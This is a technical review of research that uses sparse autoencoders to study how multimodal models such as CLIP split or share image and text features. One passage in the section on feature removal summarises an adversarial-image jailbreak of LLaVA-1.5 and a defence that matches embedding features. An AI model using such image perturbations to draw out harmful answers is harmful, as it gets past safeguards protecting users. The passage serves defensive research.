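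Yan and colleagues trained their SAE on about 2.9 million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with cleaned-up captions. The SAE had 1,024 features, as many as CLIP's vectors had entries, with 32 active per input. If CLIP represents more concepts than its vectors have entries, as superposition implies, this SAE is too small to give each concept its own feature. The SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues had 4,096 features.

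### Changing the training instead

Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) aims to make a model's own vectors interpretable. The usual contrastive loss stays the same when all vectors rotate together, so single entries needn't mean anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address this in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* by adding a step at the end of the network that replaces every negative entry with zero.

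Preventing negative entries changes how the model can keep mismatched inputs apart. If negative entries were allowed, a bus could have the vector (1, 1) and a violin (1, −1). Their similarity would be $1\cdot1+1\cdot(-1)=0$, although both use the first entry. Without negative entries, the products can't cancel out, so the similarity is zero only if the two inputs have no active entry in common. Pushing mismatched inputs apart therefore produces vectors with many zeros.

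The constraint also rules out most rotations. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are allowed, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the second has a negative entry.

For one version of the contrastive loss, Wang and colleagues show that NCL is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method for finding interpretable parts in data. Training minimises:

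$$\lVert \bar{A}-FF^\top\rVert^2,\qquad F\geq 0$$

The table $\bar{A}$ records, after normalisation, how likely two altered images are to come from the same original. Each row of $F$ is the vector of one image, multiplied by a factor that depends on how common the image is. The solution is unique, except for the order and scale of the entries, under certain assumptions, including that every underlying class has at least one image that belongs only to it. For image-text pairs, $FF^\top$ becomes $F_V F_L^\top$, with one matrix for images and one for texts.

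The experiments used only images. About 90% of the entries were zero for any given image. On a set of 100 image classes, a linear classifier reached 69.4% accuracy with NCL and 68.7% with ordinary contrastive learning, so the sparsity did not reduce accuracy on this test. However, NCL can produce dead features. Wang and colleagues mention a case where 86 of 512 entries were never active.

*Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) raises a more basic objection. A photograph of a bird and one of a plane may both show sky. Because they are a mismatched pair, the loss pushes their vectors apart, and when the vectors are non-negative, this suppresses the "sky" entry even though it describes both pictures correctly. This could also be a problem for sorting features, since very common concepts may be missing from the dictionary or appear weaker than they are.

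Yan and colleagues used a variant that doesn't retrain CLIP. They trained a small network $g$ on CLIP's output vectors, using a contrastive loss on the products $g(x)\cdot g(y)$. Unlike the SAE's loss, this one depends on which caption belongs to which image. It trains $g$ to activate the same entries for a photograph and its caption, so shared features are partly a product of the training. The paper describes the outputs of $g$ as non-negative, but the network in its appendix code ends with a linear layer, which can produce negative numbers.

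### Two scores that can disagree

Once there are features, each one needs a score for how much it belongs to images or to text. Yan and colleagues introduced the Modality Dominance Score (MDS). For feature $k$ and $M$ image-text pairs, it is:

$$\mathrm{MDS}_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|a^I_{ik}|}{|a^I_{ik}|+|a^T_{ik}|}$$

Here $a^I_{ik}$ is the feature's activation on image $i$ and $a^T_{ik}$ is its activation on the matching text. The fraction is the image's share of the pair's total activation. A score near 1 means the feature activates mostly on images, and a score near 0 means it activates mostly on text. They computed the score on about 15,000 pairs.

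The first version of the paper used the activations without their absolute values. This works for SAE features, which are never negative, but not for the raw entries of CLIP's vectors. An activation of 3 on the image and −2 on the text would give $3/(3-2)=3$, but a share can't exceed 1. The revised formula gives 0.6. The first version described CLIP's scores as leaning towards text, and the revised version describes them as leaning towards images, possibly because the formula changed. A drawback of absolute values is that they ignore sign, so activations of 3 and −3 give a score of 0.5, as if the image and the text agreed.

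Papadimitriou and colleagues average the activations first and then take the ratio. Their modality score is:

$$\mathrm{MS}_k=\frac{\bar{a}^I_k}{\bar{a}^I_k+\bar{a}^T_k}$$

where $\bar{a}^I_k$ and $\bar{a}^T_k$ are the feature's average activations on images and on texts. The order of these steps can change the answer. Take a feature with the following activations on three pairs:

| Pair | Image | Text | Image's share |
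|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Average | 3.67 | 2.33 | 0.47 |

The MDS is the average of the last column, 0.47, so the feature leans towards text. The modality score is $3.67/(3.67+2.33)=0.61$, so the same feature leans towards images. The MDS counts every pair equally, and the text activation is larger in two of the three. The modality score gives more weight to pairs with stronger activations, so the first pair counts most.

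Both answers are valid. The MDS is better for determining which modality usually activates the feature more, and the modality score is better for determining which modality most of its activation comes from. But a claim that a model has more image features than text features should hold under both measures.

The scores also differ in that only the MDS needs paired data. Swapping the texts of the first two pairs in the table raises the MDS to 0.50 but leaves the modality score at 0.61. The modality score could therefore be computed from a set of images and an unrelated set of texts.

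Sparse codes cause another problem for the MDS. With 32 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active for about 3% of images and 3% of texts. On at least 93% of pairs, both of its activations are zero, so the fraction is 0/0. Yan and colleagues remove dead features, but they give no rule for pairs where a working feature is inactive for both inputs.

The rule for empty pairs can change how a feature is classified. Suppose a feature is active for 6 out of 100 images and none of the captions. Its MDS is 1 if empty pairs are skipped and 0.53 if they count as 0.5. If they count as zero, as happens when code adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, its MDS is 0.06. An obvious image feature could therefore be classed as image, shared or text. The modality score avoids this problem because empty pairs add nothing to either average.

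However, both scores can make a feature look shared even if it is never active for both an image and its caption. For example, a feature might activate for a photograph of a bus but not for its caption, and for a caption about a violin but not for the matching photograph. If the two activations are equally strong, both scores are 0.5, the value expected of a shared feature. Ruling this out requires checking directly whether the feature is active for both images and their own captions.

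### Where to draw the line

Yan and colleagues sort features into three classes by MDS, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all features' scores. Features that score below $\mu-\sigma$ are text-dominant, those above $\mu+\sigma$ are image-dominant, and those in between are cross-modal, or shared.

These cut-offs are relative, so they can't show how much a model shares between modalities. If the scores are normally distributed, about 68% of features lie within one standard deviation of the mean and count as shared, whatever the mean is. With a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a feature scoring 0.875 would count as shared, although on average the image supplies seven-eighths of its activation. A feature scoring 0.81 would count as text-dominant, even though the image supplies about four-fifths of its activation.

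The rule does worse when the features fall into two separate groups. Suppose half have scores close to 0.05 and the other half close to 0.95. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so the cut-offs are at about 0.05 and 0.95, near the middle of each group. Roughly half of all features would then count as shared, although none are. This case is plausible because Papadimitriou and colleagues found that almost all features in their SAEs respond to only one modality.

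Yan and colleagues say most features are shared, as the rule would produce for a normal distribution. But one of their experiments, on a larger CLIP model with 1,024 entries, found 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and only 44 shared entries. The stated cut-offs can't produce these numbers. If 554 entries were more than one standard deviation below the mean, the 426 image-dominant entries would have to be at least about 1.2 standard deviations above it on average for the differences to cancel. The average squared distance from the mean would then be at least $1.18\sigma^2$, but by definition it is $\sigma^2$. The experiment must have used another rule, which the paper doesn't describe.

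Fixed cut-offs, such as 0.25 and 0.75, would still be arbitrary, but they would make models comparable, because a model with more shared features would get a higher count of them. Papadimitriou and colleagues interpret their score in absolute terms, where 1 means images only, 0 means text only, and about 0.5 means both.

### What the sorted features respond to

Yan and colleagues picked two features at random from each class and looked at the images and texts that activated them most. One image-dominant feature responded to repeated patterns and the other to blue, watery scenes. Their top texts were less consistent, though some fitted, such as one mentioning "tufted upholstery". Among the text-dominant features, one responded to sentences about couples cuddling and hugging, and the other to signs of strong emotion, including the words "never" and "terrifying" and exclamation marks. The images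 for the second feature had no clear theme. The two shared features responded to people doing things outdoors and to outdoor scenery, in both pictures and text.

But six features is a small sample, and it is easy to see a theme in a handful of top-ranked examples, so Yan and colleagues also measured coherence automatically. For each feature, they took the 20 images or texts that activated it most and turned them into vectors using a separate image model or sentence model. They then compared the similarities among these 20 inputs with those among 20 random ones.

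One of their two measures, EmbSim, is the relative difference between the similarities:

$$\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{random}}}$$

averaged over all pairs of inputs. It becomes unstable when random inputs have almost nothing in common. For a top similarity of 0.30 and a random one of 0.02, the result is 14. If the random similarity is −0.02, the result is −16. The other measure, WinRate, is just the share of comparisons in which the top inputs are more similar than the random ones, so chance level is 0.5.

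The comparison covered CLIP, CLIP with an SAE, CLIP with NCL, and DeCLIP, a model whose training also compares images with images and texts with texts. The table's last two columns test the modality labels. A positive number under "image label" means that image-dominant features are more coherent than text-dominant ones on images. Under "text label", it means that text-dominant features are the more coherent ones on texts.

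| Model | WinRate, images | WinRate, texts | Image label | Text label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.007 | −0.069 |
| DeCLIP | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.005 | −0.059 |
| CLIP with NCL | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| CLIP with SAE | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.030 | 0.016 |

In plain CLIP, the text-dominant features are less coherent on text than the image-dominant ones, the opposite of what their labels suggest. With NCL or an SAE, each group is more coherent on its own modality, but only very slightly. By this measure, the SAE features are also less coherent on images than CLIP's own entries. On EmbSim, however, the SAE scores highest in both modalities, with 0.17 for images and 0.74 for texts compared with CLIP's 0.11 and 0.45, so its advantage depends partly on the measure. Yan and colleagues did not ask people to judge the features.

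### Removing and replacing features

If the labels are meaningful, removing image-dominant features should hurt performance more on a task with images than on one with text. Yan and colleagues tested this on the larger CLIP model by setting all entries with one label to zero and training a simple classifier on the rest. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random entries, because deleting hundreds of entries may hurt performance regardless of which ones are deleted.

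| Entries removed | Number | Accuracy on images | Accuracy on texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| Image-dominant | 426 | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| Random | 426 | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| Text-dominant | 554 | 76.0% | 68.3% |
| Random | 554 | 75.6% | 69.3% |
| Shared | 44 | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| Random | 44 | 77.3% | 71.0% |

As expected, removing image-dominant entries hurts performance on images more than random removal does, and performance on texts less. Removing text-dominant entries has the opposite effect. But the differences from random removal are at most about one percentage point. The model loses at most three points even when more than half of its entries are removed, so much of the information needed for this task must be present in both the removed and the remaining entries.

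Yan and colleagues ran a second test on gender, using images and captions from Conceptual Captions. They took SAE codes of pictures of men and women, removed one class of features and checked whether the result was still closer to a clear example of the original gender. In the first version of the paper, the probability of the original label for images fell from 0.834 to 0.785 without image-dominant features, to 0.828 without text-dominant ones and to 0.815 without a random set. Removing image-dominant features therefore lowered the probability only 0.03 more than removing random ones, and removing text-dominant features lowered it less than removing random ones.

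The revised version reports the results separately for women and men and leaves the random baseline out of the table. Removing image-dominant features from images changed the classification by 17.65% for women and 5.64% for men. Removing text-dominant features from captions changed it by 7.27% for women and 28.67% for men. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model represents femininity mainly through images and masculinity mainly through text. Without a baseline, another explanation is possible. Captions about men may be close to the border between the two labels, in which case removing almost any features could change the classification. An automatic classifier also chose the pictures of men and women, so stereotypes it had learned could have affected which ones were included.

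Features can also be copied from one input to another. Yan and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, the request "Please draw an animal" and mixed in entries from a reference picture of a horse. Text-dominant entries made the new picture look more like a horse. Image-dominant entries brought over background and fur-like patterns, along with distortions when the change was large. These results come from inspecting a few pictures, and the paper's descriptions of them are not fully consistent. According to the main text, text-dominant entries produce similar pictures whether the reference is a sketch or an oil painting, but according to a caption, they carry over both styles.

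The clearest effect came from an attack on LLaVA-1.5. The attackers slightly alter an image of ordinary scenery so that its CLIP vector is close to that of a white page with a harmful request printed on it. Combined with the written request, such images got a harmful answer 73% of the time. As a defence, Yan and colleagues changed the images again so that some entries of their CLIP vectors matched those of a harmless picture with a friendly message, such as "peace and love". With the same number of entries matched each time, the attack's success rate fell to 63% for image-dominant entries, 54% for random entries, 35% for shared entries and 25% for text-dominant entries.

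The difference of 29 percentage points between text-dominant and random entries is unlikely to be noise, given 50 images with 100 attempts each. The defence changed only the images, so the text-dominant entries must also carry information about pictures, in this case about the meaning of a printed sentence. A feature labelled "text-dominant" because it responds more strongly to captions on average can therefore still matter a great deal for an image.

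## Do most learned features respond to only one modality?

In most SAEs trained on joint embedding spaces, images and text activate largely separate sets of features. The most detailed evidence comes from Papadimitriou and colleagues, who used photographs and captions from MS COCO to study CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2, and AIMv2, an autoregressive model (one that learns by predicting the next element of a sequence).

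In all four models, the features' modality scores cluster at 0 (text only) and 1 (images only), with a smaller group around 0.5. The pattern is more extreme when each feature is weighted by its energy (its average activation over the data), because almost all the energy is in features that respond to one modality. The paper shows this in histograms without percentages, so it gives no exact figure for its phrase "almost all".

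Each way of counting has a weakness. The unweighted histogram includes thousands of features that are hardly ever active, and a feature that is active for only one input always scores 0 or 1. In the weighted histogram, a few features that are active for nearly every image or nearly every text can outweigh the rest. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a handful of such features in one of their own SAEs and describe them as biases that mark the modality. These features don't help determine whether images and text share a feature for "bus".

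Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, report the same tendency in CLIP with different data, and also in CLAP, a dual encoder for audio and text. They define a fully split dictionary as one in which no image and no text ever have an active feature in common:

$$\operatorname{supp}(z^I)\cap\operatorname{supp}(z^T)=\varnothing$$

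Here $z^I$ and $z^T$ are the sparse codes of any image and any text, and $\operatorname{supp}$ is the set of active features.

In real dictionaries, some features respond to both images and text. If none did, every image code would have a similarity of zero to every text code, and zero-shot classification from the codes would be impossible. Kaushik and colleagues tested zero-shot classification with several SAEs on CLIP. With codes from a BatchTopK SAE, the type that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, accuracy was 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and 17.8% on ImageNet, compared with 91.6% and 68.6% for CLIP's original vectors. This is a large drop, but guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the features that respond to both modalities must carry a fair amount of information.

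### When a feature is active and what it carries

A feature that only images activate may still represent something that captions also describe. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore use two pairs of terms. A feature is unimodal or bimodal depending on which inputs activate it, and modality-specific or cross-modal depending on the information it carries. A feature for badly cropped pictures is unimodal and modality-specific. An image-only feature for buses is unimodal but cross-modal, because the caption also mentions the bus.

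The modality score only measures activity, so Papadimitriou and colleagues also looked at each feature's direction to learn about its content. They projected image and text vectors onto the direction, which gives one number per input, and tested how well that number distinguishes images from texts. An accuracy of 100% means that the direction is a good marker of modality, while 50% means that it doesn't help tell the modalities apart. They interpret 50% accuracy as a sign that the direction is at right angles to those that encode modality.

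Many features, especially those with high energy, identified the modality very accurately, but a substantial number were close to 50% accurate, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2. So some features activate almost only for one modality, even though their directions hardly separate the modalities.

Papadimitriou and colleagues explain this by the way an SAE selects features. A feature is active only if its score is among the highest, so most scores have no effect. Their summary of the work shows one feature whose image and text scores overlap heavily, but only texts score above the cut-off.

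This effect can be large. Suppose a feature's scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 in both modalities and a standard deviation of 1 for texts and 0.7 for images. The best single cut-off would correctly tell images from texts only 54% of the time. But if the feature is active only when its score is above 3, it will be active for about one text in 740 and one image in 110,000. Its modality score will then be below 0.01, so it will look like a text-only feature.

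A slight difference in averages has a much weaker effect. If both standard deviations are 1 and the average is 0.25 lower for images, the feature is active only about 2.3 times as often for texts as for images. The explanation therefore works best for features whose highest scores differ a lot between modalities but whose typical scores are similar.

A direction at right angles to modality doesn't prove that a feature carries shared meaning, either. The feature for badly cropped pictures could have such a direction. Conversely, a direction that identifies the modality well can still contain content. In the simplified example of the modality gap, an SAE may learn the direction $(c,+g)$ for a bus in an image, which includes the content $c$ as well as the modality component $g$. A comparison with random directions would also help, since in a space with hundreds of dimensions these are nearly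 at right angles to almost every other direction.

Removing features is a more direct test of what information they carry. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained SAEs on six dual encoders, removed the unimodal features and measured how much retrieval recall fell. With SAEs that had no extra incentive to find shared features, recall fell by 0.224 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and by at most 0.039 for the other five models. This means some unimodal features in CLIP ViT-B/32 carried information that connects images with captions, while those in the other models contributed little to retrieval. These SAEs used matching pursuit, though, so the unimodal features of a BatchTopK SAE might matter more.

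### Pairs of features that connect images and text

In a modality split, the same concept activates one feature when it appears as an image and another when it appears as text. A dictionary full of unimodal features isn't enough to show a split, because the image features might represent different concepts from the text features. Showing one requires finding pairs of image and text features that represent the same concept.

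Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such pairs with the Bridge Score. For feature $i$ in the image's code and feature $j$ in the code of the matching text, it is:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[a^I_i\,a^T_j\right]\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

The first factor, the co-activation, is the average product of the two activations over matching image-text pairs. The second is the cosine similarity of the features' directions. Two features get a high score only if they tend to be active together and point in similar directions.

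Take one pair of features for buses and another for baseball, each with an image feature and a text feature. The two pairs co-activate equally but differ in direction:

| Concept | Co-activation | Similarity of directions | Bridge Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Baseball | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The evidence for a shared meaning is equally strong for each pair, but the baseball pair's score is only a ninth as high, so anyone who looks only at the highest scores would miss it. If the directions were at exactly right angles, the score would be zero however often the features were active together.

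Real pairs can differ in direction too, although less drastically. For the pair of baseball features that Lee and colleagues found in CLIP, the activations have a correlation of 0.67 and the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58. Multiplying by the cosine similarity would make the pair's score 42% lower than that of a pair with the same co-activation and identical directions.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Leaving aside any constant offset, the SAE rebuilds an image as $\hat{x}=\sum_i a^I_i d_i$ and its caption as $\hat{y}=\sum_j a^T_j d_j$. If the directions have length one, the similarity of the two reconstructions is:

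$$\hat{x}\cdot\hat{y}=\sum_{i,j}a^I_i\,a^T_j\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

The average of this sum over all matching image-caption pairs equals the sum of all Bridge Scores, so each score measures how much one pair of features adds to the average similarity between images and their captions. The baseball pair adds little, and its low score accurately reflects its role in how the model matches inputs. But when used to find concepts that images and text share, the score favors concepts whose image and text features have similar directions.

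The Bridge Score is also biased towards common features. Suppose an image feature and an unrelated text feature are each active with strength 1 for half of all inputs, independently of each other. Their co-activation is 0.25, so with a similarity of 0.1 their Bridge Score is 0.025. Now suppose two features for yaks have a similarity of 0.9 and are always active together, with strength 1 in one input pair out of 1,000. Their Bridge Score is only 0.0009, so the unrelated features score about 28 times as high. Correlation, which Lee and colleagues use, avoids this problem because it would be 0 for the unrelated features and 1 for the yak features.

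Features with a high score also don't necessarily help the model choose the right caption, because the score doesn't include mismatched pairs. Two features that are active for nearly every input raise an image's similarity to right and wrong captions alike. Results from Dhimoïla and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. In SigLIP2, unimodal features accounted for more of the similarity between matching pairs than bimodal ones did, by a measure based on co-activation. But deleting the unimodal features lowered retrieval recall by only 0.007.

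Papadimitriou and colleagues support the Bridge Score mainly with examples. An image feature for surfboards has strong links to a group of text features with related descriptions. A text feature for bananas links to image features for bananas on a table, bananas in someone's hand and cut bananas. Their online tool, VLM-Explore, maps the features as points and draws lines between the highest-scoring pairs, so anyone can look up more cases. The examples show that some concepts have separate features for images and text, and suggest that these features often don't match one to one. But without a count of how many high-scoring pairs match in meaning, it is hard to tell how common such links are.

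### Which features come back when the SAE is retrained

An SAE starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same vectors can learn different dictionaries. A feature that appears in only one of them may reflect the SAE more than the model.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 vectors, each from a different random start, or seed. They compared the dictionaries with a stability score:

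$$\mathrm{Stability}(D,D')=\max_P\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i\cdot d'_{P(i)}$$

Here $c$ is the number of features, and $P$ pairs the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one. The score is the average similarity between paired features under the best possible pairing. It is 1 if the two dictionaries contain the same directions, in any order.

The average score was 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 across the 512 features with the most energy in each run. These 512 account for about 99% of the total activation.

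Together, the two scores give no sign that the SAEs agree on their less-used features. The top 512 features contribute $512\times0.92\approx471$ to the sum of similarities, and the sum for the whole dictionary is $4{,}096\times0.16\approx655$. That leaves 184 for the other 3,584 features, an average of at most about 0.05. Unrelated directions could match at least this well. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, the closest of 3,584 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.11 to a given direction.

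This also weakens the evidence from the directions. According to the paper's appendix, the features that are worst at identifying the modality often have low energy. Many of the directions that seem independent of modality may therefore change from one run to the next. But some features with more energy also have directions that seem independent of modality, so the finding doesn't depend only on the unstable ones.

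Papadimitriou and colleagues tried seven mixtures of image and text vectors, ranging from 5:1 to 1:5, and the most-used features also stayed much the same across these. The evidence for this is weaker because the paper gives no stability score for the different mixtures, only maps made with UMAP, a method that flattens many dimensions into two. Such maps can show that the overall layout persists, but not whether individual features keep their exact directions.

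Features with low energy can still be meaningful. Papadimitriou and colleagues found rare features with a clear theme, such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, while those with high energy stood for things like "red" or "two women". A feature's energy depends on both how often it is active and how strongly. A yak feature that is active with strength 0.5 for one image in 10,000 has an energy of 0.00005. A feature that is active with strength 0.1 for every image has 2,000 times as much energy, even though the yak feature may be the most informative one for a picture of a yak.

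A single SAE is therefore least reliable for rare concepts. If it has an image feature for yaks but no matching text feature, a second training run may produce the text feature but not the image feature. A missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because leaving out a rare concept barely increases the SAE's average reconstruction error. To support claims about specialised subjects, researchers would need to train several SAEs and check that the feature reappears, or use data in which the concept is common.

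Even the 0.92 for the most-used features shows only that the result is repeatable, not that the model itself separates its concepts by modality. All five SAEs were of the same type and had the same training objective, so any bias in the method would appear in all of them.

### Why Yan and colleagues call most features shared

Yan and colleagues describe cross-modal features as the majority, which seems to contradict all this. The studies differ in several ways:

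| Study | Features | Data | When a feature counts as shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | 4,096 SAE features | MS COCO | Modality score around 0.5 |
| Kaushik and colleagues | 8,192 SAE features | Conceptual Captions | Active for at least one image and one text |
| Yan and colleagues | 1,024 entries of CLIP's vectors, or 1,024 SAE features | Conceptual Captions | Modality Dominance Score within one standard deviation of the mean |

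The choice of model can't explain much of the disagreement, because Papadimitriou and colleagues found mostly unimodal features in CLIP too. The data can't explain much of it either, because Kaushik and colleagues used the same collection as Yan and colleagues and still found that a large proportion of features never respond to both modalities. Their criterion was also generous, since it would have counted a feature active for 500 images and a single caption as responding to both.

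The definition of a feature makes a bigger difference. An entry of CLIP's vectors is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every image and text activates it to some degree. If the entry's absolute values have the same distribution for images and texts, the image's share of the activation will average 0.5 over many pairs, even if the entry's values for a photograph and its caption are unrelated. A sparse feature, by contrast, is zero for most inputs and can easily score 0 or 1. We should therefore expect CLIP's own entries to score near the middle whether or not they represent meaning shared between images and texts.

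The relative cut-offs also tend to put most features in the shared class, and the one count that Yan and colleagues report contradicts their claim that most features are shared. Their paper is therefore weak evidence for that claim, and it doesn't refute the finding that most SAE features are unimodal.

The SAE results may also depend on dictionary size. Yan and colleagues and Kaushik and colleagues both trained SAEs on CLIP vectors with 32 active features per input, but Kaushik and colleagues used a dictionary eight times as large. A smaller dictionary has less room for separate image and text versions of each concept, so it may merge some of them. None of the three studies tests this by changing only the dictionary size.

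There is better evidence that the type of SAE matters. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports more shared features with matching pursuit, in the same four models that Papadimitriou and colleagues studied. In its example, a picture of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may first activate separate features and then, in later steps, a shared one for "zebra".

Dhimoïla and colleagues added a small reward for similar codes to the training of a matching-pursuit SAE. The great majority of its features were bimodal. On CLIP, the SAE explained 83.7% of the variance in the vectors with the reward and 85.9% without it. On SigLIP2, the two versions were practically equal. Dictionaries with very different shares of unimodal features can therefore reconstruct the same vectors almost equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't show which dictionary is closer to how the model represents its concepts.

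## Does a concept shared by image and text have one direction or two?

Good reconstruction can't show how a model represents a concept that images and text share. Three papers from 2026 use other evidence and reach different conclusions. Kaushik and colleagues argue that separate image and text features come largely from training SAEs only to reconstruct. Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that bimodal features connect images with text, while unimodal ones mostly indicate the input's modality. Lee and colleagues argue that the model itself often represents one concept with two directions, one for images and one for text.

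If images and text share one direction for "bus", a researcher can find it through captions and then use it to search or edit images. If they have separate directions, the researcher has to find both and know that they represent the same concept.

### Splits that come from the training objective

Kaushik and colleagues start with a proof. Suppose every image-text pair in a dataset has a similarity above some positive number $c$, and a fully split dictionary rebuilds every vector exactly, with at most $K$ active features per vector and no negative activations. Then another dictionary can also rebuild every vector exactly, with at most $K+1$ active features per vector, such that every image shares an active feature with its text.

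The reasoning is that a pair can't have a positive similarity if all its image features are at right angles to all its text features. At least one image feature and one text feature must point partly the same way. Take a photograph whose vector is a single image feature $d_1$ and a caption whose vector is a single text feature $d_2$, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. We can write the text feature as:

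$$d_2 = 0.5\,d_1 + 0.87\,r$$

where $r$ has length one and is at right angles to $d_1$. If we add $r$ to the dictionary, the caption can use $d_1$ and $r$ instead of $d_2$. It now has a feature in common with the photograph, and the reconstruction is still exact.

So a split dictionary is never the only option for aligned pairs, but the alternative in the proof is impractical because it adds a new direction for every pair, which would be almost three million for Conceptual Captions. The overlap between the two codes can also be tiny. If each code has 32 equally active features and $c$ is 0.3, the theorem guarantees a product of only about 0.0003. The proof doesn't show that the shared direction represents anything the photograph and caption have in common.

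To get a useful dictionary, Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse penalty to the reconstruction loss:

$$\lambda\sum_k\sqrt{(a^I_k)^2+(a^T_k)^2}$$

Here $a^I_k$ and $a^T_k$ are the activations of feature $k$ on an image and its caption, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the image and caption each activate one feature with strength 1. The sum is $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ if they activate the same feature and $1+1=2$ if they activate different ones, so the penalty is smaller when they share a feature.

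The full method also uses random masking. In the CLIP experiments, it hides a random fifth of the features from both members of a pair at each training step. If this hides the text version of "bus", the caption has to be encoded with another feature, which may be the one the photograph uses. Hiding frequently used features also allows unused ones to be trained, so fewer end up dead.

They tested the method on CLIP and on a version of CLAP for music and text. The table shows zero-shot classification accuracy using only the sparse codes. The first two tasks use images and the last two use sound.

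| Task | Plain SAE | Group-sparse | Group-sparse with masking | Original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.7% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ImageNet | 30.3% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| Music genres (GTZAN) | 37.6% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| Instruments (NSynth) | 26.5% | 30.3% | 35.4% | 33.9% |

On music, the codes do about as well as CLAP's original vectors. On ImageNet, they recover only a small part of what the plain SAE loses. The method also allows some control, though the evidence here is a single example. When Kaushik and colleagues strengthened a "violin" feature in the code for "A peaceful song", the closest music clip changed from one without a violin to one with a violin in the background, and then to one with violin as the main instrument.

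Part of the improvement may come from the group-sparse SAE having two learned offsets, one for images and one for text, while the standard SAE described in the paper has only one. A second offset can absorb a constant gap between the modalities, which removes one reason for an SAE to learn separate features. The published comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

Having more shared features does not guarantee a better connection between the modalities. On SigLIP2, the full method raised the number of features active for both modalities from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288, but ImageNet accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 48.1%, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell slightly. When trained on MS COCO instead of web images, even the plain SAE had 5,364 of 8,192 features active for both, yet its ImageNet accuracy was only 18.9%. A feature counts as shared if it is active for just one image and one text, so many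 of these features may do little to connect the two modalities.

### A reward for similar codes

Dhimoïla and colleagues begin with what they call the Iso-Energy assumption: if a concept is truly shared, its feature has the same energy in both modalities. In their paper, energy means the average squared activation, so the assumption for feature $k$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\left[a_k^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\left[a_k^2\right]$$

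This is a reasonable way to narrow down the possible dictionaries, but it doesn't define sharing. Like the modality scores, equal energy can't show that a feature responds to the same thing in images and text. A shared feature could also fail the test. Captions often leave out background objects, so a "bus" feature may be active more often for photographs than for captions.

In practice, their training uses a different condition. The SAE gets a small reward for a high cosine similarity between the codes of matching images and texts:

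$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\left(a^{I}_{i},a^{T}_{i}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the ordinary SAE loss, $a^I_i$ and $a^T_i$ are the whole codes of pair $i$, and $\beta$ is about 0.0001. Identical codes have equal energy, but dissimilar codes can too, so the experiments test a reward that depends on pairs, not the Iso-Energy assumption by itself.

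The strength of the reward has to be chosen carefully. On CLIP, the reward had almost no effect at strengths below 0.0001. Above 0.001, the SAE learned features that were active for every input, which makes all codes more similar without linking each photograph to its own caption.

A reward like this might also create shared features that the model doesn't have. To check, Dhimoïla and colleagues built artificial vectors from known features. Each vector contained one strong feature found in only one modality, plus 19 shared concepts. Each shared concept had clearly different directions in the two modalities in one dataset, and almost identical directions (cosine similarity 0.999) in the other.

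When the directions differed, the reward had little effect. The average similarity between the activations of the learned and true features was 0.83 without the reward and 0.81 with it. When the directions were almost identical, the plain SAE scored only 0.29 and learned false unimodal features. The reward raised the score to 0.52, which is still far from full recovery. The test leaves out intermediate cases, such as the baseball features in CLIP, which have a cosine similarity of 0.58.

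They then trained matching-pursuit SAEs on a million vectors from each of six dual encoders, with and without the reward. The table's second and third columns show what share of the total Bridge Score, and so of the average similarity between images and their captions, comes from feature pairs with at least one bimodal feature. The last column shows how much retrieval recall falls when the unimodal features are removed from the SAE trained with the reward.

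| Model | Bimodal share, plain SAE | Bimodal share, with reward | Recall lost, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 25% | 81% | 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61% | 80% | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 80% | 94% | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 90% | 94% | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 58% | 69% | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 41%–42% | 60% | −0.006 |

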